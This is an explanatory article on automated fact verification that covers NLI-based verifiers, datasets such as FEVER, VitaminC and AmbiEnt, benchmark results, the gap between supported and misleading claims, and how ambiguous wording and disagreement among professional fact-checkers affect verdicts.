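# Ambiguity in automated fact verification: how unclear claims and evidence lead to wrong verdicts on misleading content

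## How an automated fact-checker reaches a verdict

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a statement agrees with evidence. It grew out of journalism, where organisations such as PolitiFact check public statements by hand. According to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021), a single check takes several hours or even days, which is far too slow for the amount of text people now post. In the automated version, a program called a verifier reads a statement (the claim) together with passages that bear on it (the evidence) and returns a verdict, usually Supported, Refuted or Not Enough Evidence.

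Automated fact-checking assumes that a claim has one meaning, that the evidence is good enough to settle it, and that a claim supported by evidence is safe to believe. Much misleading content breaks one of these assumptions. A headline may have two readings, a statistic may lack a date, and an accurate sentence may omit a fact that would change the reader's mind.

### From claim to evidence

The FEVER dataset (short for Fact Extraction and VERification) gave automated fact verification its present form. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) uses the claim "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the ..." as its main example.

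A fact-checking system first has to find claims worth checking. Guo and colleagues describe two tests, check-worthiness and checkability. A claim is check-worthy if the general public would want to know whether it is true, and checkable if readily available evidence could settle it. "I woke up at 7 am today" is not checkable because nobody can collect the evidence, and "cubist art is beautiful" is not checkable because it is an opinion. The riots claim passes easily because it gives a place and a ranking, and reference works cover both.

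The next step is extraction. The riots claim can already be understood on its own, but in a real post it might read "They took place in the most populous county in the USA, and the city never recovered." Software would have to split that sentence in two and replace "they" with a name. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used a large language model (LLM) for this step. The model split each sentence into single statements, resolved pronouns and partial names, restored missing times and comparisons, added context that the sentence presupposed, and checked that the result was verifiable.

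The system then retrieves evidence. The first FEVER system ranked Wikipedia pages, and then the sentences on those pages, by the words they shared with the claim, giving rare words more weight. Many later systems compare learned numerical representations of the texts instead. Checking the riots claim requires two sentences from different pages, one stating that the riots took place in Los Angeles County and one stating that this county is the most populous in the country. The claim never mentions Los Angeles, so a search on its words alone may well miss the page about the county. When Thorne and colleagues replaced parts of their system with perfect human answers, they found that picking the right sentences was the hardest part of the task.

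Current pipelines also look for an earlier fact-check of the same claim before gathering evidence, and write an explanation after the verdict. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes this sequence, which is now covered by CheckThat!, a series of shared tasks for fact-checking software. The 2026 round added a task of writing a full fact-checking article with citations.

### Comparing the two texts

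The comparison step comes from an older task, natural language inference (NLI), which is to decide how one text, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected about 570,000 such pairs by showing people photo captions and asking them to write new ones. As a premise, the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which may or may not be true of the photo.

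To apply this to fact-checking, a developer uses the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) report in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* that the winning team in the first FEVER competition did this, joining all the retrieved sentences into one long premise. The labels for the two tasks correspond one to one, as *ProoFVer* (2021) states for its own verifier. The table applies them to the riots claim; the evidence in the contradiction row is invented.

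| NLI label | Evidence (premise) | Verdict on the riots claim |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The riots occurred in Los Angeles County. Los Angeles County is the most populous county in the USA. | Supported |
| Contradiction | The riots occurred only in Los Angeles County. Another county has more people. | Refuted |
| Neutral | The riots occurred in Los Angeles County. | Not Enough Evidence |

The neutral row shows why joining the sentences matters. Neither of the two real sentences entails the claim by itself, so a verifier that correctly classifies each one separately will find both neutral and return Not Enough Evidence for a claim that Wikipedia fully supports. Several teams in 2018 classified sentences separately and then combined the results. About 17% of FEVER claims need more than one sentence of evidence.

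Natural language inference fits fact-checking closely but not perfectly. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences about a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking and are neutral if they do not. The Bowman dataset mostly avoids this problem by using photo captions, so that both sentences in a pair describe the same scene. A fact-checker has no photo, so it has to establish or assume that the claim and the evidence concern the same event.

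Neutral and Not Enough Evidence also differ in scope. Neutral describes one premise, whereas FEVER's annotators chose NotEnoughInfo, the dataset's name for Not Enough Evidence, when nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim. These claims came with no evidence sentences, so Thorne and colleagues had to create training examples by pairing each claim with a sentence from the nearest page or a random sentence. After the 2018 competition, volunteers rechecked 618 claims that systems had got wrong and found new evidence that could support or refute 87 of those labelled NotEnoughInfo. In practice, the verdict often means that the search did not find enough of the evidence that exists.

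Most systems never assess whether the evidence is reliable, so a Supported verdict does not establish that a claim is true. Guo and colleagues therefore prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false".

### From three scores to one label

A typical NLI classifier ends its comparison by producing three scores, one per label. The scores can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three results.

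Suppose a verifier gives a claim the scores 2.0 for Supported, 1.6 for Not Enough Evidence and 0.1 for Refuted. The three powers of e are 7.39, 4.95 and 1.11, which add up to 13.45. So:

- Supported: 7.39 / 13.45 = 0.55
- Not Enough Evidence: 4.95 / 13.45 = 0.37
- Refuted: 1.11 / 13.45 = 0.08

The verifier reports the label with the highest probability, Supported, and usually drops the rest. A much easier claim might have scores of 4.0, 0.5 and −1.0, which softmax converts to 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. The user again sees "Supported" and cannot tell this near-certain verdict from the earlier one, which was barely better than even. Because the three probabilities always sum to 1, the classifier also cannot give both Supported and Refuted a high probability, even for a claim with two readings that deserve opposite verdicts.

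Much the same narrowing happens earlier, in the training data. Bowman and colleagues had five people label each of about 57,000 pairs and accepted any label chosen by at least three of them. This gave 98% of the pairs a label, but all five people agreed on only 58%. Training a classifier on the majority label leaves out this disagreement. The usual summary of such data is inter-annotator agreement, which measures how far people labelling the same items agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On one such measure, Fleiss' kappa, Bowman and colleagues report 0.70 overall and 0.60 for neutral, the label with the least agreement.

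### FEVER and VitaminC

FEVER holds 185,445 claims, while earlier fact-checking datasets with usable evidence had a few hundred. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for instance by negating them, swapping in another person or place, or making them more general. In a separate round, annotators labelled the claims without seeing the source sentences. Agreement was 0.68, about the level Bowman and colleagues reached on a simpler task.

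Two choices in the making of FEVER matter for unclear claims. Thorne and colleagues left out the 6.63% of claims that annotators flagged as too vague or ambiguous, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered." Verifiers trained on FEVER therefore learned from claims that people had screened for clarity. The guidelines also told annotators to label cautiously. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships, so the right label is NotEnoughInfo.

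A system must also supply evidence for each claim it marks as supported or refuted. Precision is the share of the selected evidence that is correct, and recall is the share of the correct evidence that was selected. Measured against the selections of experts who had no suggested time limit, FEVER's ordinary annotators scored 95% precision and 72% recall, so nearly all the evidence they chose was sound, but they missed more than a quarter of what they should have found. The first FEVER system got 31.87% of verdicts right when it also had to supply correct evidence, and 50.91% when it did not. Within months, the best of 23 competing teams reached 64.21% with the evidence requirement.

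High scores on FEVER did not reliably show that a verifier was using the evidence. Patterns in how people had worded the claims let a model do surprisingly well without seeing any evidence. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, built a dataset to remove that shortcut. They paired the same claim with versions of a Wikipedia sentence from before and after a factual edit. In one example, the sentence gave sales of the Prius car family as 4.7 million before the edit and 5.264 million after it. The claim that Prius sold fewer than 5 million is Supported by the old version and Refuted by the new one, though the two passages are nearly identical.

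When the evidence was swapped for its near-opposite, a verifier trained only on FEVER changed its verdict in just 56% of cases. Adding VitaminC examples to its training data raised that to 86%.

### Verifiers in 2026

People now use verifiers for two jobs. The first is journalistic: checking a public claim by searching for evidence, which may come from anywhere on the web. The second is checking what an LLM has written against a document already in hand, such as the article it was summarising. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* calls this second job grounded factuality. The verifier judges whether the document logically supports the statement, not whether the document is correct.

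Fact-checking social media posts and fact-checking LLM output can overlap. Niwa and colleagues took questions about misleading posts from Japanese social media, had LLMs answer them, and checked the 1,913 resulting claims against web sources. One claim was that calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee. According to an approved source, users currently pay nothing, so the verdict was Refuted. Each verdict has a reference date because fees and rules change. All six LLMs tested as verifiers did worse on claims that answered the question directly, which matter most to users, than on claims about side details.

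Verifiers broadly follow two designs. The first is a small model fine-tuned (trained further) for this one task. *MiniCheck* (2024) is the best-known example. Part of its training data came from two larger models. GPT-3.5 split a claim into single facts, and GPT-4 wrote two sentences that together, but not separately, established each fact. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing all the sentences and others that each left one out. The full document supports the claim and the others usually don't, so the model has to check every part of the claim. The resulting model has 770 million parameters and scored 74.7 to GPT-4's 75.3. Running it on a 13,000-claim test cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4.

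MiniCheck returns only two labels, separated by a score threshold of 0.5. It merges contradiction and neutral into "unsupported". This works for checking summaries, where any unsupported sentence is a fault, but it doesn't distinguish statements that the document contradicts from those it never mentions.

The other design is a general LLM with written instructions that define the labels. The prompt in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts a claim as supported if its facts appear in the evidence or follow from it. The *AfrIFact* (2026) prompt requires that the claim be accurate and that "there is nothing significant missing". With the same model and evidence, an accurate claim with a damaging omission would pass under the first definition but should fail under the second.

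*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 LLMs with a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, after setting aside ambiguous items and correcting wrong labels. It used macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label, then averages the results so that rare labels count as much as common ones. MiniCheck scored 81.2, behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 86.0 and OpenAI's o1 at 85.4. With nine worked examples added to the prompt, all but one of the LLMs improved, and o1 scored highest. MiniCheck fell behind mainly on claims that required several steps of reasoning.

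A newer type of model now leads the field. The main public ranking, LLM-AggreFact, tests whether a verifier can tell supported from unsupported statements, using 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. It scores verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of supported claims they accept and the percentage of unsupported claims they reject, so accepting every claim would score 50. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the top five on 15 November 2026 were all "decision models", which answer a fixed question with a probability instead of writing text: nimble-v4-max from Bespoke Labs (79.5), Cloudflare's Clef (79.0), Perplexity's Decider and TypeSafe's Jev (both 78.7), and Liquid AI's d1-ultra (78.5). Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which they sell, combines several models and scored 79.51.

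The order within that group means little, because Hobbs and Hinson put the margin of error on their own score at about one point either way, which is as wide as the gap between first and fifth place. The kinds of error are more informative. One commercial decision model that they ran alone accepted 89% of supported claims, but it also accepted 33% of unsupported ones. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions written by experts, none of the leading systems scored much above 60. In all of these tests, the systems were given the right document and didn't have to search for it.

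## The difference between false and misleading

A high score on these tests shows that a verifier can judge whether a document supports a statement. People who consult a fact-check usually want more than that. They want to know whether the statement is true, whether it will leave them with a false belief, and sometimes whether the speaker meant it to. A claim can have any one of these properties without the next:

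- Supported by the evidence at hand but not true: "Prius sold fewer than 5 million", checked against an old Wikipedia sentence after sales had passed that mark.
- True but not misleading: "Los Angeles County is the most populous county in the USA."
- Misleading in effect but not meant to mislead: an accurate report that a doctor died shortly after a vaccination, by a journalist who only wanted to report the death. Some readers conclude that the vaccine killed him.

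A speaker can also try to mislead someone and fail. A seller might truthfully tell a buyer who has already seen the repair bills that a car "has had one owner", hoping to suggest that it is in good condition.

Support is a relation between a claim and the evidence, and a verifier has both. Whether the claim is true depends on the world, whether it misleads depends on what readers come to believe, and whether the speaker meant to mislead depends on their state of mind. The claim and the evidence alone seldom settle any of these questions.

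### What a Supported verdict assumes

Anyone who treats a Supported claim as safe to believe relies on four premises, and each can fail.

1. The claim has one meaning. In a 2014 column, the American politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. The fact-checking site Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and gave a rating of Mostly True. PolitiFact took it to include any American and gave Mostly False, as Lee and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, report.
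2. The evidence represents what is known. In April 2021 Snopes rated as Unproven a rumour that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact rated it False. A search can also return the one study that favours a claim and miss several that go against it, and then the verdict will be Supported.
3. Evidence that entails a claim shows that the claim is accurate. It doesn't if the evidence is itself wrong or out of date, like the old Prius sentence.
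4. An accurate claim does not mislead. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), the most popular Facebook story in the run-up to the 2020 US election was about military ballots in the trash, mostly votes for Donald Trump. The story was real, but the headline left out that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

Better search and more reliable sources would help with the two premises about evidence, but a perfect verifier with perfect evidence would still mark the ballots headline as Supported.

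### The effect of accurate posts on vaccination

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much misleading content mattered when COVID-19 vaccines reached the American public in 2021. A post's total effect depends on how much it influences each reader and how many people see it. They used survey results and AI to estimate the effect of more than 13,000 Facebook posts.

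Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were more persuasive per reader, but few people saw them. Unflagged vaccine-sceptical posts had 46 times their total effect. Penn Engineering reports an estimated fall of 2.3 percentage points in users' intention to get vaccinated, which Allen roughly converts into 3 million people who might otherwise have had the vaccine. At the 46-to-1 ratio, the flagged posts account for about 0.05 of a percentage point.

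One of the most viewed links was a true story in a reputable newspaper about a doctor who died shortly after his vaccination. It drew tens of millions of views, several times as many as all the COVID-19 links Facebook flagged in the period combined.

The figure of 3 million is uncertain because it estimates actual vaccinations from stated intentions. An error in that step would affect flagged and unflagged posts alike, so the comparison between them is more reliable. Some unflagged posts may also have contained errors that no fact-checker looked at. MIT Sloan (2024) attributes the effect mainly to misleading content from mainstream news outlets.

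### Implicature, lying and misleading

The doctor story never stated that the vaccine caused the death. Readers inferred it because they would not expect a newspaper to mention the vaccination if it were irrelevant. The philosopher Paul Grice used the term "implicature" for something a speaker conveys in this way without stating it.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to cooperate by giving as much information as the situation needs, having grounds for what they say, being relevant and being clear. Suppose a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." Literally, the answer gives only the garage's location. The driver assumes the answer is relevant, which it would be only if the garage might be open and selling petrol, so he concludes that the passer-by means this too.

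A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, as the passer-by would by adding "but it's closed". Cancelling an entailment produces a contradiction, as in "Two dogs are running, but there are no animals". Natural language inference, as most verifiers use it, tests for entailment, so it checks what the speaker stated but not what they implied.

Jennifer Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) bases its account of lying on the same distinction. Roughly, lying is saying something you believe to be false while presenting it as true, whereas misleading is causing a false belief, often by saying something true. In one of her examples, a dying woman asks how her son is. The person at her bedside saw him yesterday, when he was well, but knows he has since been killed. Replying only that he was well yesterday is not a lie, but it misleads her into thinking he is still alive.

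Lying must be intentional, but a person can mislead by accident. A speaker misleads only if someone comes to believe something false, whereas a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it.

Many people feel that misleading someone is less wrong than lying to them. Saul argues that, except in special cases, it is no better. A checker that tests only the literal statement would then clear speakers who have done something no better than lying. Even if Saul is wrong, the audience ends up with the same false belief that a lie would have given them.

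### Deniability and intent

In *The logic of indirect speech* (2008), Steven Pinker, Martin Nowak and James Lee analysed another reason for speakers to use ambiguous wording. Their example is a driver stopped for a traffic offence who wants to bribe the police officer but can't tell whether the officer is corrupt. The table gives invented costs for the driver's choices and assumes that half of all officers are corrupt.

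| Driver's choice | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | $200 ticket | $200 ticket | $200 |
| Offer a bribe openly | $50 bribe | $5,000 for an arrest | $2,525 |
| Hint at a bribe | $50 bribe | $200 ticket | $125 |

A corrupt officer understands the driver's hint and takes the money, while an honest one may understand it but can't prove what the driver meant. Hinting is therefore better for the driver than an open offer whenever an arrest is worse than a ticket, and better than saying nothing whenever the bribe costs less than the ticket.

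A public speaker can use the same method on a mixed audience. Suppose a candidate says her opponent "was involved in" a fraud inquiry. Her supporters take this to mean he was a suspect. When a journalist objects, she answers that her opponent was involved as a witness. A verifier that finds a record of his testimony may well return Supported. Some people also reword claims so that automated checkers will misjudge them.

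Careless people often write ambiguous sentences, so an innocent second reading doesn't prove that the speaker planned the ambiguity. A fact-checker therefore needs evidence of intent to call a claim a lie, and that evidence is rarely available. PolitiFact mostly avoids the word "lie". Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, read a random sample of 858 of its checks and found none that accused a speaker of lying.

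Calling a claim misleading requires evidence about the audience, but not knowledge of motive. In *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) argue that researchers who use the word should define it and demonstrate that the information does mislead people. They add that the researchers themselves were presumably not misled. Few fact-checkers could run an experiment for each claim, but they can at least name the false belief they expect readers to form and explain how the wording leads to it, which gives others something specific to dispute.

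### Ambiguity and half-truths as cues to deception

Evasive wording might also help expose a deceiver. Hazra and Majumder (2023) tested this in *To Tell The Truth*, using transcripts of 150 sessions of a 1950s American television game show. In each session, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and the host read out a sworn statement of facts about that person. Four judges questioned the contestants and voted for the one they thought was real.

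The two impostors could lie. The real contestant had to answer truthfully, but the group received $250 for every wrong vote, so they gained by giving answers that were true but unhelpful. One woman told the judges that she hadn't gone to England by boat because she gets seasick, but she didn't say how she got there, and all four judges voted for someone else.

Hazra and Majumder had GPT-4 label each exchange in four ways: whether the answer agreed with the sworn statement, and whether it was ambiguous, overconfident or a half-truth (accurate but misleading because of what it omits). GPT-4 then used the labels to choose a contestant and chose correctly in 59 sessions, including the one with the seasick traveller.

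| | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Judges, who could see and hear the contestants | 41.3% |
| GPT-4 with the four labels | 39.3% |
| GPT-4 without them | 34.7% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

Leaving out the half-truth label lowered the score by 7 points, more than leaving out any other label, while leaving out ambiguity lowered it by 4. But with only 150 sessions, the margin of error on each score is about 8 points either way, so even GPT-4's lead over guessing is uncertain. The ambiguity label also covered random and evasive answers, such as mentioning Pennsylvania when the subject was Tennessee, as well as statements with two meanings.

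A more important limitation than the sample size is that every contestant in the game had a reason to deceive, whereas most people who leave something out of a social media post are just being brief. A system that treated every incomplete or ambiguous statement as a sign of deception would accuse many honest people. Systems built to detect half-truths in public claims instead look for the specific missing fact.

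### How PolitiFact grades partial truth

Professional fact-checkers have long had to give verdicts on claims that are neither plainly true nor plainly false. PolitiFact uses a scale of six ratings, the Truth-O-Meter:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but leaves out important details or takes things out of context |
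| Mostly False | Contains some truth, but ignores critical facts that would give a different impression |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

PolitiFact's scale measures accuracy and completeness together, so a claim with no errors can fall below True because of an omission. FEVER's three labels cannot express this. However, readers can't tell from a middle rating alone what is wrong with a claim. In 2012, PolitiFact gave Half True to a Barack Obama advertisement which stated that Mitt Romney and Paul Ryan had both backed proposals to outlaw abortion even in cases of rape or incest. This was accurate for Ryan but wrong for Romney. A claim that was accurate throughout but lacked context could receive the same rating. Adair (2012) reported in *Half-truths fill the air* that Half True made up 22% of all PolitiFact's national ratings and 32% of those on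 advertisements.

The wording of ratings has also been a problem. Mostly False was called Barely True until 2011. *Introducing, Mostly False* (Selby, 2011) explains that readers objected to giving deceptive claims credit for small elements of truth.

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, attacked fact-checking as a whole. They objected that fact-checkers give one rating to statements containing several facts and rate predictions about events that haven't happened. They thought both habits rested on an assumption that facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation, so that a politician who disagrees with the checker must be lying.

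Nieminen and Sankari's sample gives some support to the complaint about method. A third of the checks gave one rating to a compound claim. In 11%, possibly including some of the same checks, the rated claim was one the researchers considered uncheckable, such as a prediction, an opinion or a vague statement like Trump's that he had been tougher on Russia than Obama. But the researchers themselves had trouble agreeing on which claims were too vague or ambiguous to rate. Their inter-annotator agreement was only 0.53, compared with 0.92 on which claims were compound. Vague or ambiguous claims were rare in the sample, which probably lowered their agreement on them.

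Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had generalised too far from examples produced by organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently. She offered a study showing that fact-checkers largely agree with one another. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that agreement might come from shared political bias as easily as from shared access to the truth. He is right that agreement alone can't establish accuracy, but it was still worth checking for disagreement, because widespread disagreement would have been strong evidence against the fact-checkers.

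Chloe Lim, then a doctoral student at Stanford, compared ratings by PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, which awards up to four "Pinocchios" for falsehood. A preliminary version of her study found about 70 claims from the 2016 presidential campaign that both had checked, and reported that 14 had received completely opposite ratings. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, showed that this result arose because Lim had cut each scale in two, so neighbouring ratings such as Half True and Three Pinocchios counted as opposites. No claim had a rating from the top of one scale and the bottom of the other. According to Lee and colleagues, her published article of 2018 found that the two organisations agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less so in the ambiguous range between them.

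Later comparisons have mostly confirmed this. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) studied statements that Trump made as president. The *Post* and PolitiFact almost always agreed on whether a statement was false or misleading, but the correlation between their grades was only 0.45. The *Post* gave a seemingly random spread of Pinocchios to claims that PolitiFact rated Half True. For example, the *Post* gave the maximum of four to Trump's boast that he had won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once received an award for donating land.

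Lee and colleagues found much less disagreement. They matched 749 Snopes claims with PolitiFact's and found just one real conflict, over Carson's use of "anyone". The two organisations had rated 228 of the claims differently, but Lee and colleagues did not count the other 227 as real conflicts. They attributed 59 of those to a difference of focus. For example, Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise False, because salaries hadn't changed, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False, because their office budgets had gone up. The two organisations were at least partly disagreeing about what the claim meant, so the count of one understates how often unclear wording divides professional fact-checkers.

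Professional ratings are therefore a sound standard for automated fact-checking at the ends of the scale but a weak one in the middle. A verifier trained on one organisation's Half True ratings partly learns that organisation's rating habits, a problem that also arises when dataset annotators disagree.

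## Claims with two or more distinct meanings

The word "anyone" gave Ben Carson's claim about voter fraud two distinct meanings, and the verdict depended on which one the fact-checker chose. A verifier that returns a single label cannot explain that choice, as a journalist can in an article.

Ambiguity is hard to define for software because sentences have far more possible meanings than people notice. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of the ways words such as "every" and "some" can combine. In one collection, 5% of sentences had at least 650,000 possible analyses each, though few of the differences between them would matter to a reader.

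Liu and colleagues therefore counted only differences in meaning that change an inference. Each item in their dataset, AmbiEnt (short for Ambiguity in Entailment), pairs a premise with a hypothesis. An item is ambiguous if different readings of either text lead to different NLI labels. These labels correspond to fact-checking verdicts, so by the same definition, a claim is ambiguous if its verdict depends on how people read it.

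### Five types of ambiguity

The table gives an AmbiEnt example of each main type, slightly shortened, with the premise as the evidence and the hypothesis as the claim.

| Type | Evidence | Claim | Verdict on each reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical: a word has several senses | John and Anna are married. | John and Anna are not a couple. | Married to each other: Refuted. Each married to somebody: Not Enough Evidence |
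| Syntactic: the words can group in several ways | This seminar is full, but interesting seminars are being offered next quarter too. | There will be more interesting seminars next quarter. | Further seminars that are interesting: Supported. Seminars that are more interesting: Not Enough Evidence |
| Scope: a word like "not" or "many" can apply to more or less of the sentence | The novel has been banned in many schools. | The novel has not been banned in many schools. | It is false that many schools have banned it: Refuted. Many schools have not banned it: Not Enough Evidence |
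| Reference: an expression can pick out different people, things or times | It is March, and the couple plan to marry next December. | They plan to marry next year. | December of next year: Supported. The coming December: Refuted |
| Pragmatic: the literal meaning differs from what a speaker would normally convey | I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car. | The cat was not hit by a car. | "I'm sorry to tell you": Refuted. "I'm worried that": Not Enough Evidence |

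The wedding example is the most troublesome for a fact-checker because its two readings lead to opposite verdicts. In each of the other four examples, one reading leaves the claim undecided.

Evidence can be ambiguous even when the claim is clear. In the examples about the marriage, the wedding and the cat, the claim has one meaning and the evidence has two. This is the usual pattern in AmbiEnt, where 74% of ambiguous items have an ambiguous premise, 33% have an ambiguous hypothesis, and 7% have both.

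Liu and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 ambiguous items from AmbiEnt by type. About 45% of the ambiguities were pragmatic, 20% lexical, 9% syntactic, 8% scope and 3% reference. The rest were figurative or did not fit a category. The pragmatic share is large because they counted readings broadly. One pattern they used to generate items was a sentence like "When I was young, I was obsessed with the supernatural", which suggests that the speaker no longer is. Grice would have said that this sentence has one meaning and an implicature. AmbiEnt counts the sentence with and without the implicature as two readings, so some of its "ambiguous" items have only one literal meaning.

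### One claim, two verdicts

Suppose a post says, "All the vaccines don't protect against the new variant." There are four vaccines, and the evidence states that two of them protect against the variant and two do not. Of the people who see the post, 60% take it to mean that not all the vaccines protect, which the evidence supports. The other 40% take it to mean that none of them does, which the evidence refutes. (The post and the percentages are invented.)

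A verifier whose probabilities matched the split among these readers would give 0.60 to Supported and 0.40 to Refuted, so it would report Supported. Out of 1,000 readers, 400 would see a Supported label on a claim they take to mean that no vaccine works. Reporting Refuted would be worse, because 600 people would see their correct belief labeled false. Not Enough Evidence would be wrong for everybody, because the evidence settles both readings.

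The single label doesn't show which reading the verifier checked, and showing the probability would not fix this, because a clear claim with thin evidence might also score 0.60. More evidence could raise the clear claim's score, but it would not settle what the writer of the vaccine post meant.

Ambiguity also makes the training data unreliable. If five annotators label the vaccine claim independently and the majority wins, as in Bowman and colleagues' dataset, the label will be Supported about 68% of the time and Refuted about 32% of the time, depending on which five people did the work. A verifier later tested on this claim will be marked wrong if it chooses the other reading.

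Liu and colleagues replace the single label with a label set, which contains every label that is correct under some plausible reading. For the vaccine post, the set is Supported and Refuted. Three labels allow seven sets: each label alone, each pair, and all three together. A developer can train a model to score each label separately, so that a high score for one does not lower the others, and return every label that scores above a threshold. Alternatively, the model can choose one of the seven sets.

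A set with two verdicts shows the user that the verdict depends on how the claim is read. AmbiEnt also includes a rewritten sentence for each label that makes the intended reading clear. In the vaccine case, these might be "Not all the vaccines protect against the new variant" and "None of the vaccines protects against the new variant".

However, the label set does not record how many readers chose each verdict. A claim that splits its readers 60/40 gets the same label set as one that splits them 95/5, although the second is much less likely to mislead anyone. Soft labels have the opposite weakness, because they record the share of annotators who chose each verdict but not their reasons.

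### How Liu and colleagues built AmbiEnt

AmbiEnt has 1,645 items, of which 35.2% are ambiguous. The researchers wrote 142 of the items themselves or took them from textbooks and existing datasets. For the rest, they had a language model write new pairs patterned on ones that two annotators had labelled differently in an earlier NLI dataset. The model wrote about 104,000 pairs, which automatic filters reduced to 16,826 that looked likely to be ambiguous.

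Linguistics students then annotated 2,616 of these pairs, with two students assigned to each. Each student chose one or more labels for a pair and, if they chose more than one, rewrote the sentence to fit each label. The researchers reviewed the results together and kept 1,503 pairs. The rewritten sentences are on average 2.36 words longer than the originals, so a writer can often remove an ambiguity by adding a few words.

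The 35.2% figure doesn't measure how common ambiguity is in ordinary claims, because the researchers went looking for it. In fact-verification data, Seo and colleagues found that 159 of 1,749 items from 14 datasets were ambiguous in some way. They traced 29.6% of those cases to the language of the item, a category that also includes vagueness, which gives a rough estimate of 2.7% of all items. The true share is probably higher, because people inspected only the 344 items on which language models had produced a reasonable argument against the recorded label. An earlier filter had also removed about 42% of the original statements, many of them unclear when read alone, such as "This is not considered overpopulation."

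Ambiguity can distort a comparison of verifiers. MiniCheck ranked second of nine before Seo and colleagues removed the ambiguous items and corrected wrong labels, and fifth afterwards. On the ambiguous items alone, OpenAI's o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4, while random guessing would score roughly 50. The score was low partly because these items were chosen because language models had disagreed with their labels, and partly because the test accepted only one answer to questions that had two.

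### Nine readers for each item

Liu and colleagues tested whether ambiguity explains why annotators disagree. They gave ambiguous AmbiEnt items to crowdworkers, and nine people reviewed each item in three steps.

1. The worker chose a single NLI label for the original pair.
2. The worker saw the ambiguous sentence with three possible interpretations and marked the plausible ones. Usually two were genuine and the third was a distractor, which the researchers made by machine-translating the sentence into Yorùbá and back.
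3. The worker labelled the pair again with each interpretation in place of the original sentence.

Agreement on the original pairs was barely above chance (kappa 0.12). After disambiguation, kappa rose to 0.67, close to the 0.70 that Bowman and colleagues reported for ordinary NLI pairs. On the wedding item, three workers chose entailment, two neutral and four contradiction. All nine chose entailment when the sentence specified December of next year, and all nine chose contradiction when it specified the coming December.

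Most of the disagreement therefore came from people labelling different readings rather than from carelessness. The workers also accepted the genuine interpretations as plausible 96.7% of the time, and for 89.7% of the items a majority recognised every reading and confirmed its label.

Unlike readers of a social media post, the workers were shown the alternative readings, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have noticed a second meaning unprompted. They had also passed a qualification test and had experience of natural language inference (NLI) labelling. They accepted the distractor 46.7% of the time, partly because some of the back-translations were faithful paraphrases, but part of the high acceptance rate for genuine readings may reflect a general willingness to say yes.

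### Language models on AmbiEnt in 2023

Liu and colleagues then tested language models, the newest of which was GPT-4. In the main test, they told each model that the item was ambiguous, gave it four worked examples, and asked it for the different readings and their labels. Three crowdworkers checked each response, which counted as correct if at least two of them found every reading plausible and agreed with the labels. GPT-4 was correct on 32% of items and ChatGPT on 18%, compared with 89.7% for the dataset's own disambiguations.

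The GPT-4 figure comes from 50 items, so it could easily be off by 13 points. It may also be too high. One item has the sentence "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", which leaves it unclear whether following his dreams was her advice or his reason for ignoring it. ChatGPT wrote two versions by repeating the sentence and adding that he therefore does, or does not, follow his dreams. The versions have different labels, and workers sometimes accepted such answers, but neither addition identifies the words that make the sentence ambiguous. A fact-checker who received them would learn little more than that the claim could be true or false.

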